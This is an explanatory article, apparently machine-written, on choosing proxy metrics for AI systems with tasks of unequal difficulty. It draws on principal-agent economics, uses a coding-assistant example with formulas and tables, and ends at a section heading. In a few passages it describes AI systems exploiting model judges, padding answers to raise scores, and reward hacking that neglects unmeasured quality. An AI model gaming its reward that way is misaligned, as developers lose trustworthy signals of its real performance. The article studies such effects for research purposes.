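# Choosing proxy metrics for AI systems that perform several tasks of unequal difficulty

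## What is a proxy metric, and why is it hard to choose one for several tasks at once?

A proxy metric is a measurable score that stands in for the *true objective*, which is what a developer actually wants from an AI system. For most useful work, nobody can measure the true objective directly. Developers therefore depend on proxy metrics both to train a system, by rewarding behavior that scores well, and to choose among finished systems, by comparing their scores.

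If a system does only one thing, choosing a proxy is fairly easy in principle, because you can pick the score that tracks performance most closely and varies least for other reasons. But most systems do several things. A score may track one task well and another badly, some tasks take far more effort to improve than others, and progress on one can make another easier or harder. The score that most resembles the objective is therefore not always the best proxy, as economists found while studying pay schemes for managers.

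### The objective and its stand-in

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem in AI as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. In one of their examples, a developer wants a self-driving car to drive safely and comfortably. No one knows how to write that as a formula, so a natural proxy is how closely the car imitates recorded human drivers. Model A might predict human driving a little better than model B on wide roads but handle rare hazards worse. Because hazards make up so little of the data, A can get the better score even though it is by far the more dangerous car.

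The score and the goal sometimes coincide, as when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides whether the proof holds. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls such tasks "crisp", meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. "Fuzzy" tasks, at the other end of the spectrum, have criteria that are hard to state, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is any good. Many jobs contain some of each, so the developer can measure one part precisely but must rely on somebody's judgment for the rest.

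### Principals and agents

Economists encountered this difficulty long before AI developers did, and they call it the principal-agent problem. A principal, typically an employer, wants a result but sees only an imperfect measure of what the agent, typically an employee, did. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on the economics award for contract theory traces the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. The problem arises only when both are present. An employee who always acted in both parties' interest would need no bonus, and an insurer who could see every careless act could cover true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness.

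The early models gave the agent a single task. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several and found that incentive pay then affects how the agent divides attention among them, as well as how hard the agent works. They opened with a debate of the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that standardized tests cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where all tasks draw on the same limited attention, the critics can be right. A fixed wage can beat a bonus even when one task can be measured well, and the case for rewarding that task weakens as performance on the other tasks gets harder to measure.

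Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied the argument to AI. The designer is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the reward takes the place of the contract. They point out that designers often overlook some of the tasks involved. Getting coffee, for example, also includes not hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward the car for making room for other drivers so that traffic flows. The designer may therefore do better to reward speed less strongly than the available measurements would allow. The problem has the same structure as the original, although the parallel is inexact in places, since a system in training earns no wage and carries no financial risk.

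### Two ways to score a coding assistant

Suppose a developer is building a coding assistant with two tasks. Task 1 is to fix bugs. Task 2 is to write diagnostic notes and tests. The notes explain what went wrong and give the evidence for that diagnosis, and the tests would catch the bug if it came back. The developer has two candidate metrics and, for now, can use only one.

One candidate is a hidden test suite, a set of small programs that the assistant never sees, which run the repaired code and check its behavior. The score is precise in that running the suite twice on the same code should give the same result. But the suite covers only task 1, so the score would be the same whether the notes were excellent or missing.

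The other candidate is an overall grade from a judge, a language model that reads everything the assistant produced and marks it, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Better fixes and better notes both raise the grade, but it also varies for reasons unrelated to either.

The assistant is imaginary, but developers do face this choice. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report on rewards for coding agents by the developers of the Qwen language models, describes every verifier they can build as "only a proxy for human intent". According to the report, unit tests, which check code by running it, are cheap and fairly hard to cheat, though they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges capture more of it, but a system that keeps improving can learn to exploit them. Human experts capture what the user wants well and are hard to cheat, but they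 cost too much to use at the scale of training.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 60 software-engineering tasks, gives some indication of how much tests miss. A password manager can have every requested feature and still display saved passwords in plain text. The benchmark's grader, a model that inspects and runs the code, uses test output as evidence and never as the score. Of the 374 rubric criteria that can fail an attempt outright, 54% do not concern whether the code works. This share reflects what staff-level engineers chose to put in a rubric, so it measures expert opinion about good engineering more than any fixed fact about it. A rubric can also come quite close to task 2 of the example. The judge in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) checks coding agents for 28 behaviors in areas that include diagnosis, test quality and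 reporting, and it flags reliance on tests that would pass even if the code were wrong.

Model judges also make mistakes. In a study by Heiner and colleagues, three candidate model graders each agreed with a software engineer on 85–86% of verdicts about single criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark on reproducing language-modeling research, two of the four human annotators disagreed with the model judge about 16% of the time on average, and in nearly all the disagreements the human accepted code that the judge had rejected. The judge relied on similarity to a reference solution, but correct code can look quite different from the reference.

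### Sensitivity, noise and congruence

Suppose that performance on each task is a number. The simplest way to write the true objective is as a weighted sum of those numbers, where the weight d on a task is how much the developer values one more unit of performance on it. A metric's *sensitivity* to a task, written y, is how much the expected score rises when performance on that task improves by one unit. The test suite has positive sensitivity to bug fixes and zero sensitivity to notes. A metric is *narrow* if it is sensitive to only some of the tasks that matter.

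*Noise*, written σ², is the variance in the score that is unrelated to how well the system performs. It can come from which bugs happened to come up that day, or from a judge that marks the same work differently on two readings. Bias is a separate problem. Researchers have found that model judges favor longer answers and answers written by the same model as the judge. A system can learn to write longer answers and so raise its score without doing better work. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it.

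Noise means little by itself because the scale of a score is arbitrary. Multiplying every grade by ten makes the metric ten times as sensitive and its random swings ten times as wide, but adds no information. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is useful because this rescaling doesn't change it. It is the sum of the squared sensitivities divided by the noise, or y′y/σ² in matrix notation.

*Congruence* is how closely a metric's relative sensitivities match the objective's relative weights. A metric is fully congruent when its sensitivities are proportional to those weights. In the coding example, the more congruent candidate depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values notes as much as fixes, and the judge's grade responds equally to both, the grade is fully congruent. If the developer values notes only because they lead to better fixes, the weight on notes is zero and the test suite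 is the congruent one.

Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, showed that choosing the most congruent metric among those with the same signal-to-noise ratio is, in general, the right rule only if all tasks are exactly equally difficult and do not affect one another. Real work seldom meets these conditions.

### Hard tasks, and tasks that affect each other

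*Task difficulty* means how much effort it takes to improve on a task. This differs from how hard the task is to measure, though people call both kinds of task "hard". A bug in old code may be very hard to fix, even if a test can check the fix in a second. The assistant may write a clear note with almost no effort, yet two experts may disagree about its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers faced tasks that differed mainly in how well anyone could measure them, while Schnedler's result is about tasks that differ in how much effort they take.

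Tasks can also interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) takes a definition from the economics literature in which two tasks are *substitutes* if effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *complements* if it lowers that cost. The coding assistant's notes and fixes could be either. Writing a test that reproduces a fault is often the quickest way to find the cause, which would make them complements. But if the assistant has a fixed budget of time or text for each bug, a longer explanation leaves less for debugging, which would make them substitutes. Only observing the actual system can show which effect is larger.

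A table of numbers called the cost matrix, K, holds each task's own cost on the diagonal and the interactions between tasks off it, negative for complements and positive for substitutes. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, used such a matrix to compare two abstract metrics much like those in the coding example, a precise one that responds to a single task and a noisier one that responds to two. Which metric was better depended on the matrix. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, found that the best measure gives extra weight to the tasks that the agent finds easy, which is probably the opposite of what most people would guess.

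### Training a system and judging a finished one

So far, "using a metric" has meant two different things. One is training, in which the system changes in response to its score. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make behavior that earns a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from several sources.

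- An automatically checkable reward comes from a program, such as a test suite that returns pass or fail. The Qwen Team build theirs from real code changes on GitHub, and accept a test script only if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code.
- A reward model is a second model that developers fit to people's choices between answers, so that it predicts which answer people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the difficulty in statistical terms: the true utility is unobserved, and training maximizes an estimate of it.
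- A model acting as judge can supply the reward as well. Some developers add a judge or a reward model to a checkable reward, which means running another model throughout training, and *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts the extra memory and computation as a drawback.

The effect of a training metric depends on which improvements the system can make and how much effort they take, so task difficulty matters directly. It also depends on what the metric leaves out. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) shows in a formal model that a system most neglects the aspects of quality its evaluation doesn't cover, at least when effort is equally productive across all aspects. Training the coding assistant on the test suite alone encourages better notes only to the extent that writing notes helps it fix bugs.

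In evaluation, people compare the scores of finished systems and choose one. The ranking by score should match the ranking by true objective, but noise can change the order. On *sudo L7*, each model makes three attempts at each of the 60 tasks. For a model that passes half of its attempts, Heiner and colleagues estimate a 95% margin of error of about 7.3 percentage points either way, even in their optimistic case. The top two models on their leaderboard are 1.6 points apart.

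The same benchmark can produce scores for both ranking and training. *sudo L7* reports a strict pass rate on its leaderboard and also generates a continuous reward that gives credit for partial progress. The two uses overlap when a team repeatedly tests new versions and keeps whichever scores best, because the metric then gradually shapes the product through the team's choices. Still, a metric that is good for ranking finished assistants could be a poor one to train on, or the reverse. The developer of the coding assistant therefore has to choose between the test suite and the judge's grade separately for each use, and to work out what they must know about the tasks, the metrics and the system to make that choice.

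## Which metric is best when every task is equally hard?

If every task takes the same effort to improve, and work on one doesn't affect the others, a metric's value depends only on its congruence with the true objective and its signal-to-noise ratio. Each property gives a fraction between 0 and 1, and multiplying the two fractions gives the share of the best possible result that an employer can get by rewarding the metric.

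The result comes from a model of pay in which the agent is an employee and the metric determines a bonus. Assuming equal difficulty keeps the algebra short and shows the two effects separately.

### The pieces of the model

In Budde's version, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, given by the vector a = (a₁, a₂, …). If one unit of effort produces one unit of performance, the employer's benefit is d′a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …, the weighted sum that defines the true objective. The metric is y′a + ε, where y′a is the sum of the efforts weighted by the metric's sensitivities and ε is a random amount with mean zero and variance σ².

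The agent's cost of effort is ½a′a, or half the sum of the squared efforts, so each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the one before. An agent who already puts 3 units into a task faces a cost of 3 per unit for doing slightly more. The tasks are equally hard because this figure is the same for every task, and independent because it doesn't change with the agent's effort on other tasks.

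No court could verify the agent's effort or the employer's benefit, so the employer can't write either into a contract. Pay is instead a fixed amount plus s times the score, where s is the strength of the incentive. If s is zero, the agent earns a fixed wage.

The agent also dislikes risk. Noise in the score gives the bonus a variance of s²σ², and the agent would give up ½rs²σ² of guaranteed pay to remove it, where r is the agent's *risk aversion*. An agent with r = 0 cares only about average pay. The formula is this simple only because the model assumes normally distributed noise and an exponential utility function for money.

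### From pay to effort to surplus

The agent chooses the efforts that maximize expected pay minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

s₀ + s(y′a) − ½a′a − ½rs²σ²

where s₀ is the fixed part of pay. Effort appears only in the two middle terms. A little more effort on task i earns s·yᵢ per unit and costs aᵢ per unit, so the agent keeps adding effort until the two are equal. That gives aᵢ = s·yᵢ for every task, or

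a = sy.

The agent therefore divides effort in proportion to the metric's sensitivities. The employer's weights d do not affect this division because the agent's pay does not depend on them. If the metric has zero sensitivity to a task, the agent puts no effort into it.

The employer now has to choose s. The quantity to maximize is the surplus, which is the benefit minus the cost of effort and the cost of noise. Pay drops out, since it only moves money from one party to the other. As Holmstrom and Milgrom observe, the fixed part of the wage decides how the two sides share the surplus and doesn't affect its size. Putting a = sy into the surplus gives

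surplus = s(d′y) − ½s²(y′y) − ½rs²σ².

The first term grows in proportion to s and the two costs grow with its square. A small bonus is therefore always worth paying if d′y is positive, and a large enough one always costs more than it brings in. The surplus is highest at

s = d′y / (y′y + rσ²)

where it equals

½(d′y)² / (y′y + rσ²).

Noise lowers the best bonus strength because a strong bonus on a noisy score makes the agent's income risky, and the employer has to raise the fixed wage to compensate. The resulting loss is what the employer pays for the remaining risk plus the value of the effort lost because the bonus is weaker.

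If someone rescales the score, the best strength adjusts to compensate, and the effort and the surplus stay the same.

### Congruence times noise

To judge a metric, it helps to know what the employer could get without any measurement problem. If the employer could simply specify the agent's effort, the best choice would be a = d, with a surplus of ½d′d. Economists call this the *first-best* surplus. Budde splits the surplus from a metric into the first-best surplus and two fractions:

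surplus = ½d′d × cos²β × 1/(1 + rσ²/y′y).

The angle β lies between d and y when one draws both as arrows. With two tasks, put task 1 on the horizontal axis and task 2 on the vertical. An objective of (1, 1) is an arrow pointing up at 45 degrees, and a metric of (1, 0) is an arrow lying flat along the axis. The squared cosine of the angle between them is

cos²β = (d′y)² / ((d′d)(y′y)).

This fraction, the model's measure of congruence, equals 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is also the share of the first-best surplus that the employer would keep if the agent didn't mind risk. The rest is lost because the employer can adjust only s, which changes how much the agent works in the direction of y but cannot turn the effort toward d.

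The second fraction is the share of the surplus left after noise. It equals q/(q + r), where q = y′y/σ² is the metric's signal-to-noise ratio and r is the agent's risk aversion, so it depends on the metric only through q. Noise removes half of the surplus when q equals r, and a tenth when q is nine times r.

Because the fractions multiply, a metric at right angles to the objective has no value however precise it is, and a perfectly congruent metric has little value if its score depends mostly on luck.

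### The test suite and the judge's grade

We return to the coding assistant and treat it for now as if it were the employee in the model. We assume the developer values bug fixes and notes equally, so d = (1, 1), and we set r = 1. The first-best surplus is ½(1 + 1) = 1, with one unit of effort on each task.

Suppose the judge's grade responds equally to both tasks, y = (1, 1), and has a noise variance of 8. Then d′y = 2 and y′y = 2, so the best strength is 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. The agent puts 0.2 into each task, a fifth of the ideal amount. Subtracting 0.04 for effort and 0.16 for noise from the benefit of 0.4 leaves a surplus of 0.2.

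The hidden test suite responds only to fixes, y = (1, 0), and has no noise. At the best strength, which is 1, the agent puts the ideal amount of effort into fixes and none into notes. The benefit is 1 and the effort cost is 0.5, which leaves a surplus of 0.5. The narrow metric is best by a wide margin, even though it doesn't measure half of what the developer values.

| Metric | Noise variance | Best strength | Effort on fixes, notes | Congruence fraction | Noise fraction | Share of first-best surplus |
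|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's grade (1, 1) | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Judge's grade (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Test suite (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test suite (1, 0) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two metrics produce equal surplus when the variance of the judge's grade is 2, and the grade is better when the variance is lower. Even when the surplus is equal, one metric gets half the ideal effort on each task, while the other gets all of the ideal effort on one task and none on the second.

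Which metric is better also depends on the agent's risk aversion, r. With the variance still at 8 but r at 0.1, the grade yields about 0.71 of the first-best surplus, more than the test suite does. The two metrics do equally well at r = 0.25. An employer who doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk may therefore be unable to tell which metric is better, even with full knowledge of both metrics.

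### When the signal-to-noise ratios are equal

Suppose the candidate metrics have the same signal-to-noise ratio and differ only in which tasks they emphasize. Schnedler's first proposition is that the congruent metric yields the highest surplus when tasks are equally hard and independent.

This result follows from the decomposition. The noise fraction q/(q + r) is the same for every candidate, so only the squared cosine can separate them, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when y is proportional to d. For example, the metrics in the first and last rows of the table both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25, but the congruent one produces twice the surplus. Schnedler's proof instead treats the search for the best sensitivities as an eigenvalue problem whose solution points in the direction of d. He says earlier work had relied on the result, but nobody had proved it.

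The proposition shows that the fully congruent metric is best, but it doesn't rank the others. Schnedler left open which notion of similarity, if any, would rank them. Budde's formula shows that the squared cosine does when the signal-to-noise ratio is fixed. Surplus is then proportional to cos²β, so a metric 20 degrees from the objective beats one at 40 degrees.

The result also depends on which quantity is held fixed. When Schnedler fixed, instead of the signal-to-noise ratio, another measure of responsiveness from the accounting literature called the "risk minimization component", the best metric was no longer necessarily congruent. The signal-to-noise ratios of the judge's grade and a noiseless test suite are far apart, so the employer can't use the proposition to choose between them and needs the whole formula.

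### Where the model came from

The general framework comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom. In their model, an agent chooses a vector of efforts, and the principal observes one or more noisy signals. The cost of effort can be almost any convex function. The model allows for tasks that affect none of the signals, and for signals that respond to things the principal doesn't want, such as the manipulation of accounting figures.

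Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay rises linearly with the score, and they defend this with an earlier result of theirs. If the agent adjusts effort continuously over a period and can watch the results build up, the best contract is linear in the final total. They think this model fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Schnedler notes that the best contract is generally not linear in a model where the agent chooses effort only once.

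They also argue that the analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. Suppose the score has no noise, but the agent can inflate it through activity that wastes resources. The principal then offers weaker incentives in order to limit the waste, and one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best incentives are exactly the same as with noise.

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie's 1994 article *Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* put the problem into the simple form that most later authors use, with linear benefits, linear metrics and squared costs. Budde takes the surplus formula from them, as a special case of a model that allows several metrics at once, and traces the study of congruence measures back to their article. Schnedler credits the research that followed from it with showing that the employer's preferences matter once there are several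 tasks. An employer can rank metrics by signal-to-noise ratio alone when there is only one task, but the ranking also depends on d when there are several.

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a metric by two properties, its distortion and its risk. The angle between the metric and the objective measures distortion, and Budde squared the cosine of that angle so that it would translate directly into surplus. According to Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, one puzzle Baker hoped to explain this way was why employers sometimes give little weight to a measure with a high signal-to-noise ratio. A school system may test all its students but leave the scores out of teachers' pay, because paying for scores would encourage teaching to the test. In the formula, such a measure is precise but lies at a wide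 angle to the objective.

Kaarbøe and Olsen add that leaving a measure out of the pay formula doesn't remove its influence. Good test scores may convince the administration that a teacher is talented and so lead to a raise later, which gives the teacher a reason to teach to the test anyway.

### Why a fixed wage can be best

The simple model above doesn't produce Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that a fixed wage can beat a bonus even when one task is easy to measure. For the test suite, the best strength is d₁/(1 + rσ²), which doesn't depend on d₂, the value of notes. The agent would put no effort into notes under any contract based on that metric, so a strong bonus for fixes takes no effort away from them.

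The fixed-wage result needs two changes to the model. First, the tasks must compete for the agent's attention, so that effort on one makes effort on the other harder. Second, the agent must be willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, since people may enjoy working up to a point. A bonus for the measured task then has another drawback, because it draws away effort that the agent would have put into the unmeasured task without a bonus.

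Their formula for teachers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose basic skills and higher-order thinking are each worth 1 per unit of effort, and only basic skills are measured, without error. The marginal cost of each activity rises by 1 with each unit of effort on it, and by c with each unit of effort on the other. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best strength for the bonus on basic skills is 1 − c. It is 1 when the activities are independent, 0.5 when c is 0.5, and close to zero when c is close to 1 and the activities are nearly interchangeable uses of the same time. If the activities help each other, c is negative and the best strength is above 1, because the bonus then encourages thinking skills as well.

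In the extreme case, the best contract has no bonus at all, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor who remodels a home. Finishing on time is measurable, but courtesy and attention to detail are not, and they assume that the job is worth nothing without the unmeasurable part. At a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for the best split. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor earns more by spending all those hours on punctuality, so the contractor stops taking care and the job loses its value.

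That proof makes strong assumptions, since few jobs become worthless when one aspect suffers and attention is rarely so easy to move around. The milder version seems to apply more widely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point to contracts that fit it. Fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10% of sales and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that franchisees have a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because they own it, whereas a hired manager with a large sales bonus would have a reason to neglect it. Other differences between owners and managers could produce the same pattern, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would be.

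### Do people respond to metrics in this way?

In *Incentive Alignment and Reward Strength in Pay-for-Performance Contracts*, Nuño-Ledesma (2020) tested the equal-cost model almost exactly as written. In a laboratory, 88 students each chose effort on two tasks, A and B, over 32 rounds. A computer played the employer so that concern about fairness to another person would not affect the results. The angle between the metric and the employer's objective was 17.1 degrees for half of the students and 70.8 degrees for the other half, which gives squared cosines of about 0.91 and 0.11. The best reward strength was 5.47 for the well-aligned metric and 1.88 for the badly aligned one, and each student played 16 rounds at each strength.

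The predictions come from a = sy. For example, the well-aligned metric had sensitivities of 3 and 4, so at a strength of 5.47 the students should have chosen efforts of 16.41 and 21.88.

| Metric and strength | Predicted effort on A, B | Average observed effort on A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Well aligned, strong (best) | 16.41, 21.88 | 17.28, 20.66 |
| Well aligned, weak | 5.65, 7.53 | 8.51, 10.03 |
| Badly aligned, weak (best) | 18.83, 3.77 | 19.20, 5.43 |
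| Badly aligned, strong | 54.69, 10.94 | 50.15, 13.32 |

The students followed the metric closely. In the badly aligned group, task B was worth about seven times as much to the employer as task A, yet the students put more than three times as much effort into A because the metric was five times as sensitive to it. Using the wrong incentive strength cost the employer less than predicted in both groups. With the well-aligned metric, weak incentives reduced the employer's profit by about 89 points per round instead of the predicted 161, since the students worked harder than the bonus justified. With the badly aligned metric, strong incentives reduced it by about 430 points instead of the predicted 650. Setting the strength too low therefore costs the employer fairly little when the metric is well aligned. *Incentive Alignment and Effort Provision in Multitask Contracts* (Nuño-Ledesma, 2025),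 the published version of the experiment, suggests that this may help explain why weak incentives are so common.

This is good evidence for the effort rule and for the importance of congruence, at least when people know exactly how the metric works. The students had an on-screen calculator that showed the payoff from any choice. The experiment is much weaker evidence about noise, because the random part of the score ranged only from −10 to 10 and the design gave the students a very small risk aversion of 0.002, so the noise fraction was above 0.99 throughout.

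Factory work is a harder test. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks at five firms in Fujian, China. In some periods, the workers could earn a quantity bonus worth roughly 40% of base pay. Management normally inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace defects to individual workers. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it.

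The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Most of the change came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who were already paid for each unit (a piece rate) increased output by only 3.7%, and the rise in their defects was not statistically significant. The peer-reviewed version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also found a significant loss of quality only among the flat-wage workers. That makes sense if the piece-rate workers had shifted their effort toward quantity before the experiment began.

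The rise in defects supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which quantity and quality compete for the same effort, over the simpler model. If effort spent on one didn't make the other harder, a bonus for quantity would have left quality unchanged. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus was a bad idea, however, because Hong and colleagues didn't estimate what the extra defects cost the firms.

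Other experiments have found no such trade-off. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) hired 66 temporary workers to pack fundraising letters. Some earned a flat $9 an hour and others earned $8 plus 20 cents per envelope, with both wages slightly higher in the second year. Output was about the same, at 13 envelopes an hour for the piece rate and 14 for the flat wage, and the piece-rate workers made fewer mistakes, although the piece rate should have increased both output and mistakes. Errors in the accompanying paperwork averaged 0.20 per envelope under the piece rate and 0.49 under the flat wage.

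Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers inferred that an employer who counted each person's envelopes could probably check them for errors too. New workers on a two-day job had no way to find out. The piece-rate workers also earned more per hour, so gratitude could have explained the result, but after two further experiments the researchers concluded that uncertainty about monitoring was the cause. The Fujian workers, by contrast, knew from experience that nobody would trace a defect to them. A bonus for one task therefore seems most likely to harm performance on another when the agent knows what the metric doesn't measure.

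## What changes when some tasks are harder than others?

When some tasks are harder than others, the best metric for a given signal-to-noise ratio usually gives easy tasks more weight than the true objective does, and hard tasks less. Schnedler derived this result in the 2006 working paper and warned in the 2008 article that overlooking it can lead to false predictions about the use of incentives.

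The best metric gives easy tasks extra weight only when noise is harmful, but the extra weight can be large. In the example below, the best metric gives more weight to writing notes than to fixing bugs, although the developer values a fix four times as much as a note.

### Adding difficulty to the model

Schnedler changes only the agent's cost of effort in the equal-cost model, which becomes a′Ka, where K is the cost matrix. If effort on one task doesn't affect the cost of effort on another, K is diagonal, and with two tasks the cost is k₁a₁² + k₂a₂². The marginal cost of effort on task i is then 2kᵢaᵢ. Setting k₁ and k₂ to ½ gives the equal-cost model.

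As before, the agent adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That happens at

aᵢ = s·yᵢ / (2kᵢ).

The effort a task gets therefore depends on its difficulty as well as on how sensitive the metric is to it. If one task is nine times as hard as another and the metric is equally sensitive to both, the harder task gets a ninth as much effort as the easier one.

At the best bonus strength, the surplus is

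surplus = ¼(d′K⁻¹y)² / (y′K⁻¹y + 2rσ²).

K⁻¹ is the inverse of the cost matrix. When tasks are independent, it is diagonal, with entry 1/kᵢ for task i. For two such tasks, d′K⁻¹y equals d₁y₁/k₁ + d₂y₂/k₂, which is large when the metric is sensitive to tasks that are both valuable and easy.

Schnedler then holds the signal-to-noise ratio q fixed and looks for the sensitivities that give the highest surplus. They are proportional to

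(I + (2r/q)K)⁻¹d,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For independent tasks, this means dividing the objective's weight on each task by a number that grows with the task's difficulty:

yᵢ is proportional to dᵢ / (1 + 2rkᵢ/q).

If all tasks are equally hard, every weight has the same divisor, so the best metric is congruent. If some tasks are harder, their weights have larger divisors, so the best metric gives those tasks relatively less weight. The size of this reduction depends on r/q, the agent's risk aversion divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, which indicates how harmful the noise is.

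### A hard task worth four times as much

Suppose again that the coding assistant is the employee in the model. The developer values bug fixes at 0.8 per unit and notes at 0.2, so d = (0.8, 0.2). Fixes are nine times as hard as notes, with k₁ = 4.5 and k₂ = 0.5, so K = diag(4.5, 0.5).

If the developer could specify effort directly, the best choice would be about 0.09 on fixes and 0.2 on notes, for a first-best surplus of about 0.056. Even this ideal plan puts more effort into notes than fixes, because notes are much easier.

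Now suppose the developer can only reward a judge's grade but can decide how much the grade responds to each task. The formula gives weights of 0.8/(1 + 9r/q) on fixes and 0.2/(1 + r/q) on notes, so the best ratio of fixes to notes is

4 × (1 + r/q) / (1 + 9r/q).

(The working paper appears to print the second fraction upside down in its own two-task example. The version here follows from the general formula and fits the conclusion that Schnedler draws.)

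| r/q | Best ratio of weights, fixes to notes | Share of first-best surplus, congruent metric | Share of first-best surplus, best metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 62% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.6% | 4.0% |

The two weights are equal when r/q is 0.6. Above that, the best grade puts more weight on notes than on fixes, and the ratio of the fixes weight to the notes weight approaches 0.44 as the penalty for noise becomes very large.

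When r/q is 1, the best metric yields a surplus of about 0.0136, compared with about 0.0078 for the congruent metric. With the congruent metric, the assistant puts 14% of the ideal effort into each task. Switching to the best metric lowers its effort on fixes to 10% of the ideal but raises its effort on notes to 50%.

Tilting raises the share of the first-best surplus achieved by about 4 percentage points when r/q is 0.1, 10 points when it is 1 and 2 points when it is 10. The gain is small when noise does little harm, and no metric achieves much when noise is extremely harmful.

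Schnedler points out that the best metric may even be almost at right angles to the objective if the most valuable task is hard enough and the metric noisy enough. For example, if fixes were 99 times as hard as notes and r/q were still 1, the best ratio would fall to 0.08, and the metric would be about 71 degrees from the objective.

### Why the weight moves to the easy task

Schnedler finds that the best metric emphasizes the easier tasks, and rejects a plausible argument for emphasizing the hard ones. The argument is that a risk-averse agent with a noisy metric gets only a weak bonus and might therefore neglect valuable but hard work, so the metric should give that work more weight.

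The argument fails because, in this model, a weak bonus on a congruent metric reduces effort on every task by the same proportion. The assistant in the example does 14% of the ideal amount of work on fixes and 14% on notes. Since it doesn't neglect fixes more than notes, there is no imbalance for the metric to correct.

A stronger bonus would bring more effort but also more risk. For a given bonus strength and amount of noise, the risk is the same whichever task the score responds to, but the added effort depends on the task. One unit of sensitivity to notes adds s units of effort on notes, worth 0.2s. One unit of sensitivity to fixes adds s/9 units of effort on fixes, worth about 0.09s. Sensitivity to notes therefore brings more than twice the benefit for the same risk, even though a unit of notes is worth a quarter as much as a unit of fixes.

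Budde explains the result by looking at how one measures noise. An agent does little work on a task with a high marginal cost, so a metric's sensitivity to that task should count for little when one judges how risky the metric is. The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio counts sensitivity to every task equally. A metric can have a high ratio because it would respond strongly to improvements that the agent will hardly ever make. (A cost-adjusted version of the ratio corrects for this.)

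The developer can gain by moving away from a congruent metric because the first small step away loses very little surplus. If noise did no harm, changing the ratio of weights from 4 to 3 would reduce the surplus by only 2%, because the metric would still point in nearly the right direction. When r/q is 1, the same change increases the surplus by 16%, because the agent's effort responds more to the bonus. Each further step toward notes loses more than the last, and the best ratio is where the extra loss equals the extra gain.

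Schnedler describes this as a trade-off between insuring the agent against risk and getting a good division of effort. The two effects cancel when the tasks are equally hard. When one task is easier, shifting effort toward it does less harm, so the gain from lower risk is larger than the loss from a worse division.

Ratto (2006), in *Task-specific effort costs and the trade-off between risk and efficiency*, studied a related case in which each of two tasks has its own measured output and the agent prefers one of the tasks. Ratto found that the principal has to set different incentives for the two tasks even if both measurements are equally noisy, and that the stronger incentive should sometimes go on the output that is measured less precisely. Ratto's explanation differs from Schnedler's. In Ratto's model, the agent reduces risk by spreading effort more evenly over the tasks than is efficient,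 and the incentives have to allow for this.

### When the congruent metric is still best

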